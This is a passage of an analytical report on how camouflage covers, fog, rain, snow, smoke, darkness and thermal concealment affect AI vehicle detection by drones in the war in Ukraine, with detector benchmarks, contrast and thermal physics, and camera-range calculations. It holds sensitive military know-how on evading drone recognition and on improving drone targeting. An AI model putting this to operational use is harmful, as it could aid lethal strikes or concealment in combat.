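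The added pictures lowered the score on multispectral covers from 75.4 to 70.9 with Qwen and to 66.5 with Flux. Image-editing models are trained on plenty of pictures of leaves and nets but probably very few of multispectral covers, so the team had to describe the material in words, and the results looked less realistic.

They responded by training Qwen further (fine-tuning it) on a few examples of each type of cover. The method, LoRA, leaves the model's existing weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA (up to a scaling factor), where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, LoRA would learn 384,000 numbers instead of 9 million at the setting used for multispectral covers. Having fewer numbers to learn makes it feasible to train on a handful of pictures.

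The training required pairs of pictures showing a vehicle before and after someone covered it, but the team could find no real pairs. Instead, they started with photographs of covered vehicles that were not in the test set, had Qwen remove the cover and used the result as the "before" picture. They made 37 pairs for foliage, 24 for netting and 14 for multispectral covers.

Fine-tuning raised the multispectral score from 70.9 to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited pictures made up half of the training mix. The 76.5 is not clearly better than the 75.4 reached without added pictures, because the three training runs differed widely (a standard deviation of 6.4 points). The 79.8 is more convincing, with a standard deviation of 1.4. But black bars in the same half-and-half mix reached 77.3, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so it isn't certain that the realistic covers caused the improvement. Fine-tuning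 did not help with netting, and on foliage the score dropped from 74.2 to 68.9.

These scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The standard deviations cover random variation in training, but not in which photographs the team found. The 93 foliage pictures are split among seven classes, about 13 each on average, so a few unusual ones could move a class's score by several points. The team also seems to have chosen the one-quarter mix after seeing the test results, which would make the 69.9 slightly too high. But they chose the final version of each detector by its score on uncamouflaged vehicles, and one chosen by its score on camouflaged vehicles might have done better. They tried only one type of detector, and others may respond differently.

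Even so, the main result matters for Ukraine because the remedy needs little computing power. All the editing ran on a single Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre graphics card. The Avengers team already has real footage of netted tanks, so it may gain little. But a smaller developer could have usable training pictures within days, as could either army when the other introduces a new kind of cover. The same method might work against Russia's striped trucks. Todd Humphreys expects that retraining models to recognise them will take thousands of images (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026).

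### From close photographs to drone video

Drones film camouflaged vehicles from above and from much farther away, so the Dutch results may not carry over, and even the order of the three covers could change. When a vehicle is only 30 pixels long, its barrel and wheels are barely visible even without a net, so the detector has to rely more on the vehicle's rough outline and its contrast with the ground. A multispectral cover that matches the local colours might then work as well as branches, although it hindered detection least in close-ups. This is an inference, and testing it would take aerial footage of the same vehicles under each type of cover.

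Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested camouflaged vehicles from a drone, but with far better sensors than most drones in Ukraine carry. The team, mostly from Fuzhou University in China, collected 3,726 sets of images covering five categories of camouflaged vehicle. The vehicles took up only 0.014% to 0.031% of the image area, which in a five-megapixel picture is a patch about 26 to 39 pixels across.

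The test drone carried three cameras. One recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, in which paint or netting can differ from real leaves even when both look green. Another measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which helps to pick out the edges of man-made surfaces. The third was a thermal camera. A separate detector processed each camera's images. The software then matched detection boxes from two cameras by how much they overlapped and used the third camera as a check. The system scored 82.7 mAP and took 16 milliseconds per set of images on a computer small enough for a drone to carry.

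That score isn't comparable with the Dutch 56.8, because it uses the looser overlap requirement of 0.5 and the detectors were trained on camouflaged vehicles from the same collection. It does show that software can still detect camouflaged vehicles from the air, at least when it has been trained on similar vehicles and uses more than ordinary video. Wang and colleagues argue that a cover can't suppress reflected light, heat and polarisation at once. They also note that ordinary camouflage nets may weaken the polarisation signal, so each camera alone still has gaps.

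Some drones in Ukraine already have computing power comparable to the Fuzhou team's. According to CSIS, the German-designed Vector reconnaissance drone, of which Ukraine has received more than 500, carries a computer from the same Nvidia Jetson Orin family. Its cameras work day and night, but CSIS mentions no polarisation or multispectral sensor.

### Nets and trees at the front

Reports about nets in Ukraine often describe nets that have little to do with recognition. Axe (2026), in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor*, describes cheap green nylon nets that Russian crews were hanging on their vehicles in November 2026, after experiments with cages and spines. These nets are meant to physically stop the drone by snagging its propellers or keeping its warhead away from the armour. Axe thinks they may give a vehicle a few extra minutes.

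An anti-drone net protects a vehicle whether a person or software found it, and it still works after lock-on, when a camouflage net does little. It may also make the vehicle harder to recognise, because a loose green mesh over the hull blurs the outline much as camouflage netting does. But a vehicle's survival under such a net does not show that software failed to recognise it.

Evidence about tree cover is thinner, and Russian sources contradict each other. On 20 August 2026 the Russian news site Lenta.ru published Irinin's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026), with a subheading saying that Russian AI drones had learned to find vehicles under tree crowns. The story relies on the Telegram channel Военная хроника (Military Chronicle), which was commenting on footage of a strike on a Ukrainian Humvee that stood under trees and carried a RAK-12 rocket launcher.

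According to the channel, machine vision no longer needs a vehicle's full silhouette. It can combine weaker clues, such as a straight edge, a recognisable fragment, movement or a change between successive frames. The channel concluded that hiding in a forest may fool the human eye but no longer works against "smart optics".

The mechanism is plausible. Stein and colleagues' black bars show that a detector can get better at recognising vehicles from fragments.

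One successful strike is too little evidence for this conclusion. Armies publish their hits, so the footage can't show how many vehicles under trees the same drones flew past. Lenta.ru does not explain how the channel knew that software, rather than a pilot or an earlier reconnaissance flight, had found the Humvee. If the claim is true, the strike still differs from the earlier Lancet footage, in which the Institute for the Study of War saw no attacks on camouflaged targets.

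Three months later Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, argued nearly the opposite in an article by the state news agency RIA Novosti, *Эксперт объяснил, почему ИИ пока уступает оператору дрона в поиске целей* (2026). He said that teaching software to recognise a tank doesn't help when the tank is out of sight. A human pilot notices marks where a tank turned and drove into a treeline, flies down among the trees and finds a vehicle that couldn't be seen from above. The pilot also knows not to search beyond a bridge too weak to carry a tank.

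Both men could be right about their own example. The Humvee presumably showed through the leaves in places, while Kuzyakin's tank was completely hidden, and no detector can recognise a vehicle that doesn't appear in the image. For a crew under trees, the density of the canopy and the drone's viewing angle probably matter more than the drone's software. The same treeline gives much less protection in winter, when the leaves are gone.

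Kuzyakin also predicted that no AI would match a pilot at this work in the near future. That prediction is less convincing, because software can learn to look for tracks as well as tanks. Miroshnychenko (2025), in *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine*, reports that a Ukrainian program called Clarity already marks camouflaged objects and traces that suggest an enemy presence. It works on still photographs that reconnaissance aircraft take up to 20 km behind the front and bring back when they land.

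One flight produces 1,500 to 2,000 photographs. Analysts need up to six hours to go through them, or at most about 14 seconds per photograph. The company says Clarity takes 20 to 30 minutes. An analyst still writes the final report. The company trained Clarity on 100,000 images from open sources, mainly YouTube. These images probably include few well-hidden vehicles, because people seldom film what they can't see. The company gave no figures for misses or false alarms.

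## Fog, rain, snow and smoke over the front

Fog can hide a vehicle that has no net or branches on it. Bad weather can prevent automatic recognition by grounding the drone, hiding the target from the camera, or causing the model to miss a target that is still visible in the video. Training the model can fix only the last of these problems, and reports from the front rarely make clear which one occurred.

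### The fog around Pokrovsk

In early November 2025 a column of Russian soldiers drove into Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, in civilian cars and on motorbikes. In the BBC's *Fog helps Russian forces push deeper into key Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk*, a drone pilot from Ukraine's 68th Brigade said fog had prevented aerial reconnaissance for several days, and that in clear weather drones would have destroyed such a column immediately. His unit helped repel the attack but had no video of it, so he wasn't sure they had hit the whole group. The BBC verified that a widely shared video of the column was filmed on the city's southern outskirts.

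Ukraine's 7th Corps, which was defending Pokrovsk, also blamed the fog, saying on 11 November that low visibility was hampering drone surveillance and strikes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Under heavy fog, Russia presses into Pokrovsk*. It made a similar statement about reconnaissance after a day of thick fog on 28 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian troops exploit thick fog to reinforce positions in Pokrovsk, Ukraine says* (2025).

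A senior Ukrainian officer estimated that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk at a time in fog or rain, compared with no more than 10 in fair weather. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) cites this estimate but judges that the weather was not decisive and that months of Russian strikes on supply routes had done more to weaken the defence. Ukrainian soldiers had to walk 10 to 15 km to reach the front.

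Fog also covered a Russian attack on Novopavlivka on 14 November. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian volunteer, reported that the Russians had moved about ten pieces of equipment over a pontoon bridge and that Ukrainian forces noticed them too late. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* (2025), Sternenko also said that the defenders still struck two tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles. If he is right, the fog delayed detection but didn't prevent it.

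Some of these reports are about drones that could not fly. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025) reports that the 7th Corps complained of poor surveillance at Pokrovsk, while Ukrainian military sources described Russian groups advancing near Hulyaipole, farther south, in weather that grounded drones. The type of aircraft also matters, since fixed-wing drones cope better than quadcopters with some kinds of bad weather.

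A Ukrainian drone unit called Peaky Blinders saw on camera the first Russian military pickup to enter Pokrovsk through the fog, but conditions seem to have been too bad for attack drones to strike it, according to Trench Art's *First Russian Truck Enters Pokrovsk As Fog Blinds Ukrainian Drones*. Recognition software might also have found the pickup in the same video. But the accounts from Pokrovsk concern pilots, aircraft and cameras, and none attributes a missed vehicle to recognition software.

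The fog hindered Russian drones as well. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by Egypt Independent said it made moving around safer but also made things difficult for his own side. A Ukrainian assault regiment used the fog to raid Russian-held parts of the city.

On 13 November 2026, fog lay over part of Donetsk Oblast for nine hours from 4 a.m. and cut Ukrainian drone sorties in half, according to Axe (2026), in *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*. The Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of Russian troops hit fell from 688 to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. That is a drop of 36%, but one day is a small sample, and the Russian attack probably brought more soldiers into the open than usual. The figures also don't separate drones that stayed on the ground from drones that flew and found nothing.

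Even in that fog, someone spotted a column of BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicles nine miles from the contested zone. The spotter may have been lucky, perhaps because of a gap in the fog, or may have used a sensor other than an ordinary camera. By late November, the season had been much less foggy than usual. In *Russian troops love fog*, Axe (2026) expected that less fog and better Ukrainian drones could make the winter very hard for Russian forces.

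### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter light. They remove some of the light travelling from the target to the camera and add a grey glow of their own. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HazyDet*, use a standard model of this:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records for a point, J is the point's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the point and β is the strength of the scattering. The fog adds the same amount of light to a truck and to the field right beside it, so subtracting one brightness from the other removes that light and leaves the original difference multiplied by t.

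Contrast therefore falls exponentially with range:

C = C0·exp(−σR)

C0 is the contrast at close range, R is the range, and σ plays the same role as β. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 2% of the contrast is left. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, V = 3.912/σ.

With 500 metres' visibility, the extinction coefficient σ is 0.0078 per metre. A target 100 metres away keeps about 46% of its contrast, one 300 metres away about 10%, and one 1 km away about 0.04%. Because contrast falls exponentially with distance, a vehicle can seem to vanish within a short stretch of road.

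Ordinary video stores brightness in 256 steps. If a dark truck differs from a pale field by 100 steps in clear air, the difference falls to about 10 steps at 300 metres in this fog. A detector could still use that difference, although noise and video compression may hide it. At 1 km the difference is 0.04 of a step, so the frame contains no trace of the truck and a detector cannot be trained to find it. The official claim that Avengers works in fog could therefore be true of a drone close to its target, but not of one 1 km away in fog this thick.

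Flying closer restores some contrast, but the drone then covers less ground. If it can recognise vehicles only within 300 metres instead of 1 km, the area it can watch from one spot falls to 9% of what it was.

The viewing angle matters when the fog is shallow. If the same fog forms a layer 50 metres deep, a drone above it looking straight down keeps about 68% of the contrast. With the camera pointing only 10 degrees below the horizon, the line of sight passes through 288 metres of fog and about a tenth of the contrast is left. A reconnaissance drone overhead could then see a vehicle that is invisible to an FPV drone approaching low, at least until the FPV is close.

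Thinner haze matters mainly at long range. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026) examines the detection of targets smaller than a pixel, using airborne cameras that record many narrow bands of light. In its case study, haze, smoke and dust limited detection more than the other factors did, mainly when visibility was between 2 and 6 km. According to the contrast formula, when visibility is 4 km, 38% of the contrast remains at 1 km but less than 1% at 5 km. An FPV pilot would hardly notice such haze, but it could hide a vehicle from a reconnaissance drone filming from far away.

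### When thermal cameras see further

The contrast formula also applies to thermal cameras, but with a different σ, because σ depends on the size of the particles compared with the wavelength. Most thermal cameras on drones detect wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, more than ten times as long as visible light. Haze particles are usually smaller than 1 micrometre, so they scatter visible light strongly and this infrared radiation weakly. Fog droplets are often around 10 micrometres across or larger, so they weaken both.

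Thermal cameras therefore see much further than ordinary ones through haze, and often through thin fog with small droplets. If thin fog weakened infrared a third as strongly as visible light, a thermal camera would keep about 7% of a target's contrast at 1 km, compared with 0.04% for an ordinary camera. In dense fog with larger droplets, most of that advantage disappears.

Thick fog can hinder even drones with thermal cameras, according to *Heavy fog is punishing Ukraine's drones in the key city of Pokrovsk*. Dense fog and light precipitation also made both ordinary and thermal cameras much less effective when drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours, according to reports cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026). Neither account includes a measured range.

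Rain also cools a vehicle's surface and tends to bring it closer to the temperature of the wet ground, so a thermal camera may pick up less contrast even when the air is fairly clear. For *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025), Chen, Bin and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology collected 13,353 pairs of visible and infrared drone images in conditions that included fog, rain and snow. Their detector learns to rely more on whichever camera is more useful in the current conditions. This should help in haze or darkness, but it can't help much when neither camera shows the target.

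Some "thermal" test images contain no heat information. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) made its thermal images by converting ordinary photographs to grey and recolouring them to look thermal. Fog that hid a vehicle in the original photograph would also hide it in the recoloured one, so such images can't show whether a real thermal camera would do better in fog.

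### How much training recovers

Levy Birkental and colleagues isolated the effect of fog by adding it to the same pictures at ten strengths. They tested two versions of YOLOv5m, a widely used detector, on video of drones filmed from the ground. They trained one version only on clear pictures and the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. They trained each version three times and averaged the strict mAP scores.

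| Fog strength | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.11 | 4.7 | 31.4 |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

The detector trained on clear pictures lost a third of its score in the lightest fog. At a fog strength of 0.07, its recall fell from 92% to 38%. The boxes it still drew fitted about as well as before, with an average overlap of around 0.75. It missed targets mainly because its confidence scores for them fell below the threshold. An operator could recover some of these targets by lowering the threshold in fog, but this would also produce more false alarms.

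Fog at a strength of 0.09 lowered the first detector's score by 47.9 points, and training on fog recovered 32.0 of them, or two-thirds. Most of that loss therefore occurred because the detector failed to recognise objects that were still visible in the picture. In the thickest fog, the same training recovered only 13% of the loss. Better training might recover some of the rest, but much of it is probably due to information that the fog had removed. The fog-trained version also scored about 9% lower in clear air, a small drawback for a unit that expects a foggy month.

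These figures may not carry over to vehicles on the ground. The drones in the test mostly appeared against plain backgrounds such as sky, where fog removes what little contrast there is. Levy Birkental and colleagues note that WARLearn, a method tested on everyday objects in busier scenes, gave stable results across the same range of fog strengths. The artificial fog in the drone test was also thickest in the middle of each picture, where most of the drones were, regardless of distance, so its strengths can't be converted into metres of visibility. With the fog spread evenly, the detector trained on clear pictures scored 11.4 in the thickest fog instead of 2.2.

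Feng and colleagues collected 11,600 photographs of cars, trucks and buses in haze, all from a drone's viewpoint, which is the relevant one in Ukraine. Of these, 600 were taken in real fog and the rest had haze added by computer. They trained their detector on artificial haze first and then on real fog, and it beat its closest competitor by 1.5 points on the real fog pictures. The detector also estimates the distance to each part of the scene, since distant objects look smaller and foggier.

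A simpler approach is to clean up the picture before detection. Feng and colleagues report that this often does too little to improve detection and can remove fine details needed to find small objects. Software can stretch ten steps of grey into a hundred, which makes a truck easier for a person to see, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor.

The Avengers team could measure the effect of real fog by recording visibility along with its video and comparing recall on foggy and clear days. As with camouflage, the team would also need a record of the vehicles present that doesn't depend on the video.

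### Rain, snow and ice

Rain reduces contrast as fog does, but usually less. It also leaves drops on the lens, which blur or distort part of the picture. A drop stays in the same place in the frame, so one that covers a strike drone's aim point can obscure the target throughout the final approach. Wet roads and armour reflect the sky, and mud covers paint and markings, so a vehicle may look quite different from the dry-weather images used in training. Training can help a model handle mud and reflections, but not a completely blurred lens.

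Levy Birkental and colleagues compare their fog results with earlier tests of the same detector in simulated rain. Those tests also involved finding drones, not vehicles. The detector's mAP at the looser overlap requirement fell from 95.6 to 47.9 in torrential rain, and training on pictures with added bad weather recovered 35.4 points. Heavy motion blur reduced the score even more, to 21.9. Wind that shakes a light drone may therefore also harm recognition, especially under dark clouds, when the camera needs a longer exposure.

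Snow can partly cover vehicles and make them blend into the background, as it did in the real drone video from northern Sweden used in *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The main test video was filmed from a height of 250 metres, with 5 to 10 cm of fresh snow on the ground, and the average car in it was about 40 pixels long. A small detector trained on other Swedish winter videos found 45% of the vehicles, and 54% of its detections were correct.

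The researchers then had a second network learn from unlabelled winter footage and combined it with the detector. Recall rose to 56% and precision to 65%. The paper's results table shows the mAP score rising from 46.6 to 58.2, but its introduction gives the gain as only 2.8 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the original difficulty came from the snow, because the study has no comparison without it. Still, both armies have plenty of unlabelled video, and this kind of training wouldn't need people to draw boxes around half-buried trucks.

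Falling snow appears to be a problem for thermal detectors too. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on thermal images with computer-generated distortions. One detector scored 77.6 on clean images, 7.9 with added snow and 33.9 with added frost. Blending its weights with those of the model it started from raised the snow score to 14.6 at best. A snow effect drawn over an image differs from real snow filmed by a thermal camera, so these results suggest a risk but don't reliably show how much performance would drop at the front.

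Winter can also make targets easier to find. Bare trees provide less cover, and snow shows the tracks of people and vehicles, as the company Gurzuf Defence pointed out in RBC-Ukraine's *Зима на фронті* (2026), though fresh snowfall covers them again. Warm engines and bodies often stand out more against cold ground in a thermal camera. Green netting presumably stands out against snow too, unless snow settles on it or the crew replaces it with a white cover.

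Condensation on the lens and glare from snow were the main winter problems for cameras, according to RBC-Ukraine. Heated optics can prevent condensation. Ice forms when temperatures near zero combine with wind, humidity and precipitation, and Dmytro Slediuk, who heads research at the drone school Dronarium, said these conditions were often more dangerous to equipment than severe frost.

Freezing weather limits drones in ways that retraining the detector can't fix. 24 Kanal's *Как мороз и снег меняют войну дронов и наземных роботов* (2026) reports that ice on the lens can make a reconnaissance drone useless even when its electronics still work. Ice on the antenna distorts the radio signal, so the pilot may lose control. Cold batteries shorten flights by about a third, so a drone that flies for an hour in summer may last only 40 minutes. That leaves less time to search and to take a second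 look from another angle.

Much of this weather has little effect on attack drones that don't need a picture. In Objectiv's *Дождь, снег и туман не останавливают* (2026), the Ukrainian commander Vasyl Leshchenko says that strong wind affects Russian fibre-optic FPV drones, but bad weather doesn't affect Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. A Shahed can fly to stored coordinates without seeing its target. Russia has also fitted some Shaheds with thermal cameras and video links to chase moving trains, and fog should still hinder those.

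### Smoke and lock-on

An army can use smoke to reduce visibility where it chooses. According to *SmokeSeer* (2025), ordinary smoke strongly scatters visible light but is largely transparent to thermal cameras, although they can see hot smoke close to a fire. If a smoke cloud leaves only 2% of a vehicle's visible contrast but weakens infrared a tenth as strongly per metre, the vehicle keeps about 68% of its thermal contrast, and a drone with a thermal camera can still find it.

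To block thermal cameras as well, armies use smoke with larger particles, such as brass or graphite flakes, or they burn material that produces hot smoke. Heavy flakes tend to settle quickly and wind thins any cloud, so the protection may be brief.

Researchers have tested detectors in real smoke, though not in this war. For *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022), they filled a scene with smoke from professional machines, measured its density, and photographed the scene from a drone and a ground vehicle, with matching pictures taken without smoke. A test like this can show how much smoke makes a given detector miss a vehicle, which footage from the front usually can't. A test with military smoke and a thermal camera would be more useful for Ukraine.

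Russian forces have used smoke during the war to hide the Kerch Bridge, which connects Crimea to Russia, but this doesn't show that smoke defeated any recognition software. A weapon can also aim at a bridge's fixed coordinates through smoke, while a truck can use the smoke to get away.

Once a drone has locked on to a target, the effect of smoke depends largely on whether the target moves. Smoke that drifts between them blocks the view as a tree or building would. At 100 km/h, a drone flies about 83 metres during three seconds without a view. A truck at 40 km/h travels about 33 metres in that time, and if it turns inside the smoke, the software has to search for it again when the view clears. If the target is a parked howitzer, the drone can continue towards its last known position. Smoke should therefore protect moving vehicles better than parked ones, unless it appears early enough to prevent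 the lock-on.

The edge of a smoke cloud, like other obstacles, could pull a tracker's lock off its target, and a hot smoke grenade could do the same to a thermal tracker. Both risks are inferred from how trackers work, and confirming them would take a flight test.

Smoke also shows that something is worth hiding. An analyst who sees a sudden white cloud on a road can send another drone to look without waiting for software to identify the vehicle.

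## Night, thermal cameras and heat concealment

Russian forces increasingly move supplies, vehicles and fresh troops after dark, according to 24 Kanal. Ordinary cameras need light to film them. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but they show a target only if it looks warmer or cooler than the ground around it, and they usually have far fewer pixels than daylight cameras.

### What a thermal camera measures

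The power that a square metre of surface emits depends on its temperature and its material:

M = εσT⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature. Soil, leaves, cloth and most paints are close to 1, while shiny metal can be below 0.1. With an emissivity of 1, ground at 10 °C emits about 364 watts per square metre and a truck at 12 °C about 375, or 3% more.

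Thermal cameras can detect much smaller temperature differences than that. Resilience Media reports that the Oko Pro, a Ukrainian camera with 640 by 480 pixels, has a sensitivity better than 0.03 °C.

Emissivity matters because a surface that emits poorly reflects well. The camera receives both kinds of radiation and can't separate them, so the surface appears to have a temperature Ta that may be far from its real one:

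Ta⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)Ts⁴

Ts is the apparent temperature of whatever the surface reflects. A clear night sky can look like −40 °C to a thermal camera. Under it, cloth at 15 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 looks like 13 °C, but metal foil at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.05 looks like −36 °C. The formula is a simplification, since cameras use only part of the infrared spectrum, but it explains why a foil blanket can appear much colder than the ground around it.

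The camera's own processing can also hide a target. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports that thermal cameras typically reduce a 12- to 16-bit signal to the 256 brightness steps of ordinary video, and that most adjust this conversion from frame to frame. With the simplest conversion, each step covers 0.16 °C in a scene that spans 40 °C, so a truck one degree warmer than the ground differs from it by six steps. If a fire in the same frame widens the span to 200 °C, the truck differs by barely more than one step. Other conversions lessen this problem, and software can avoid it with cameras such as the Oko Pro, which can send uncompressed 16-bit video, according to dev.ua's *Oko Camera introduces thermal imaging camera for computer vision algorithms*.

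### Why targets fade around dawn and dusk

The thin sheet metal of a parked truck heats up quickly in the sun and cools quickly at night, while the soil beside it changes temperature more slowly. The truck therefore tends to be warmer than the ground by day and cooler by night. At thermal crossover, which usually happens some time after sunrise and again around sunset, the two reach the same temperature and the truck fades from the thermal image.

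Thermal crossover, when a vehicle and the ground are at nearly the same temperature, may not last long on a clear morning. If a truck goes from 3 °C cooler than the ground to 5 °C warmer in two hours, the difference stays below half a degree for about 15 minutes. Cloud, rain and wind keep both closer to air temperature, so the low contrast can last much longer. Different parts of the truck reach the ground's temperature at different times, and a running engine stays hot throughout, so crossover mostly protects vehicles that have stood still for hours.

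Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured how low thermal contrast affects detectors. They trained versions of YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on thermal video of flying drones. The best detector missed 65% of the drones that had about the same apparent temperature as their background, compared with 38% of the others. It also did badly on very small targets and against cluttered urban backgrounds. The choice of training data affected the results more than the model's version or size did.

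The targets in this test were drones in flight, and the test didn't record whether the low contrast occurred at dawn or dusk. A truck is bigger, but it stands among stones, puddles and bushes at different temperatures, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for vehicles. It is still reasonable to expect more misses at thermal crossover, because the cause, low contrast, is the same.

### How many pixels a truck gets

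The Kurbas-640-Alpha, a thermal camera made by the Ukrainian company Odd Systems, has 640 by 512 pixels, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Sting Interceptor Drones Now Equipped With Kurbas Thermal Imaging Cameras*. If a lens spreads a 32-degree view over 640 pixels, each pixel covers 0.05 degrees, or 0.87 metres at 1 km. A seven-metre truck seen side-on is then 8 pixels long and about 3 high at 1 km, and 27 pixels long and 9 high at 300 metres.

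Makers of thermal cameras usually calculate their advertised ranges from Johnson's criteria, a rule derived from tests in which people looked at military vehicles through night-vision equipment. Under the usual version, an observer needs about 2 pixels across the target to notice it, 6 to tell a tank from a truck and 12 to tell one type of tank from another. *EOIR Rugged Day Night PTZ Surveillance Camera*, a maker's data sheet, uses target sizes of 2.3 metres for a vehicle and 0.95 metres for a person. With the 32-degree lens, those sizes give the following ranges.

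| Task | Pixels across the target | Range for a vehicle | Range for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is there | 2 | 1,320 m | 540 m |
| Tell the broad class | 6 | 440 m | 180 m |
| Tell the exact type | 12 | 220 m | 90 m |

The data sheet's stated ranges assume that the target differs from its background by 2 °C and that the observer succeeds only half the time. Real ranges would be shorter at crossover, when that temperature difference nearly disappears.

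The rule describes how many pixels people need, and a detector may need more or fewer. Even at 300 metres, the truck would count as a small object by the TNO study's standard, and off-the-shelf detectors did badly on small objects. So at 1 km through this lens, a detector could reasonably label a target "vehicle", but a label such as "T-72" would be close to a guess.

A longer lens makes a target larger in the image but narrows the view. Resilience Media reports that the Oko Pro comes with lenses from 6 to 150 mm. Assuming a common pixel size of 12 micrometres, the truck at 1 km would be 3 or 4 pixels long through the shortest lens and 87 through the longest. But the longest lens has a view only about 3 degrees wide, so a drone searching with it would have to sweep back and forth and could easily miss the truck.

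A camera with more pixels avoids that trade-off. The same company is developing one with 1,280 by 1,024 pixels and plans to start production in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Four times pixels of anything before it* (2026). It would have four times as many pixels in total and twice as many across the truck, so the ranges in the table would double with the same field of view.

### Night cameras on Ukrainian drones

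Thermal cameras are now common enough on Ukrainian drones to strain the supply of parts. Ukraine uses up Europe's yearly supply of thermal sensors in about five months, according to Zoria's *Ukraine uses up Europe’s yearly supply of thermal sensors* (2026). Odd Systems has partnered with The Fourth Law, whose lock-on module CSIS watched, to produce more thermal cameras and autonomy modules, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026).

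The two companies' products already fly together on the Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, a night strike drone that costs 48,000 hryvnias. According to the maker's description, reported by 24 Kanal, it can lock on to a target from 50 to 800 metres away. A neural network recognises the object near the end of the flight, and the pilot can still correct the aim point. At 800 metres, the truck would be only 10 pixels long through the 32-degree lens. That may be enough for a tracker to follow a warm patch that the pilot has selected, but it is too little to identify most vehicles. This is consistent with the drone locking on first and recognising the target later, when it looks bigger.

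The pilot still has to find the target in the thermal picture, as DroneXL stresses about another drone with the same module.

Lock-on has its own problems at night. Lenhard and colleagues note that the uncooled sensors in most such cameras react slowly, so moving objects leave a trail. The cameras also pause periodically to recalibrate behind a shutter. At its top speed of 120 km/h, the Lupynis would travel 17 metres without a new picture during a half-second pause. The Oko Pro produces 60 pictures a second, but some export-restricted cameras produce fewer than nine, which at that speed means more than 3.7 metres between pictures.

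The Kurbas-640 Beta thermal camera lets crews switch image modes during flight to suit the conditions, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian Odd Systems presented a new generation thermal imaging camera for drones*. Andrii Taganskyi, who runs Odd Systems' camera business, said in *New cameras from Odd Systems are making drones faster* (Biggs, 2026) that the company can tune image processing to the heat signature of a particular kind of target, so that pilots or software can identify it from farther away. He gave no distances. Such tuning might make other kinds of targets harder to see, or the same kind when its heat signature changes, for example because the engine is cold.

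The firmest figure for recognition in thermal video is for a camera with an automatic targeting module, which Odd Systems and The Fourth Law offer for drones that hunt Shaheds. The companies state a detection accuracy of 80% and a range of up to 1,000 metres, depending on the weather, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian companies unveil camera with auto-targeting module against Shahed attack drones* (2025). They don't define accuracy, so the figure could be recall, precision or something else. A Shahed is also an easier target than a truck, because it has a hot engine and often flies against a cold, empty sky. No comparable figure seems to exist for vehicles on the ground at night.

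Some drones use low-light cameras, which amplify the available visible light. Biggs describes the Svitlych-662 as a low-light colour camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. With the same field of view as a 640-pixel thermal camera, it would put three times as many pixels across a truck, and its picture would look more like the daylight images used to train most detectors. The camera may show nothing on an overcast night far from any lamp or fire. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s Bulava drone can now hunt in the dark*, reports that new batches of the Bulava, a longer-range strike drone, carry one camera for both day and night.

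### Cloaks and ponchos

A heat cloak has to make a soldier look as warm as the ground nearby, which is harder than blocking body heat. A resting person gives off about 100 watts. If all of that heat passes evenly through two square metres of cloak in still air, the outside settles at roughly 5 °C above air temperature. A marching soldier produces several times as much heat. Insulation delays the warming, and a loose cut lets some warm air escape at the bottom, away from a camera overhead.

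A Russian field manual, quoted in translation in Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones* (2025), tells soldiers to hang the cape in the shade for at least an hour before use so that it isn't too warm. It also tells them not to let the cape press against the body, because the places that touch will soon "glow" in a thermal camera.

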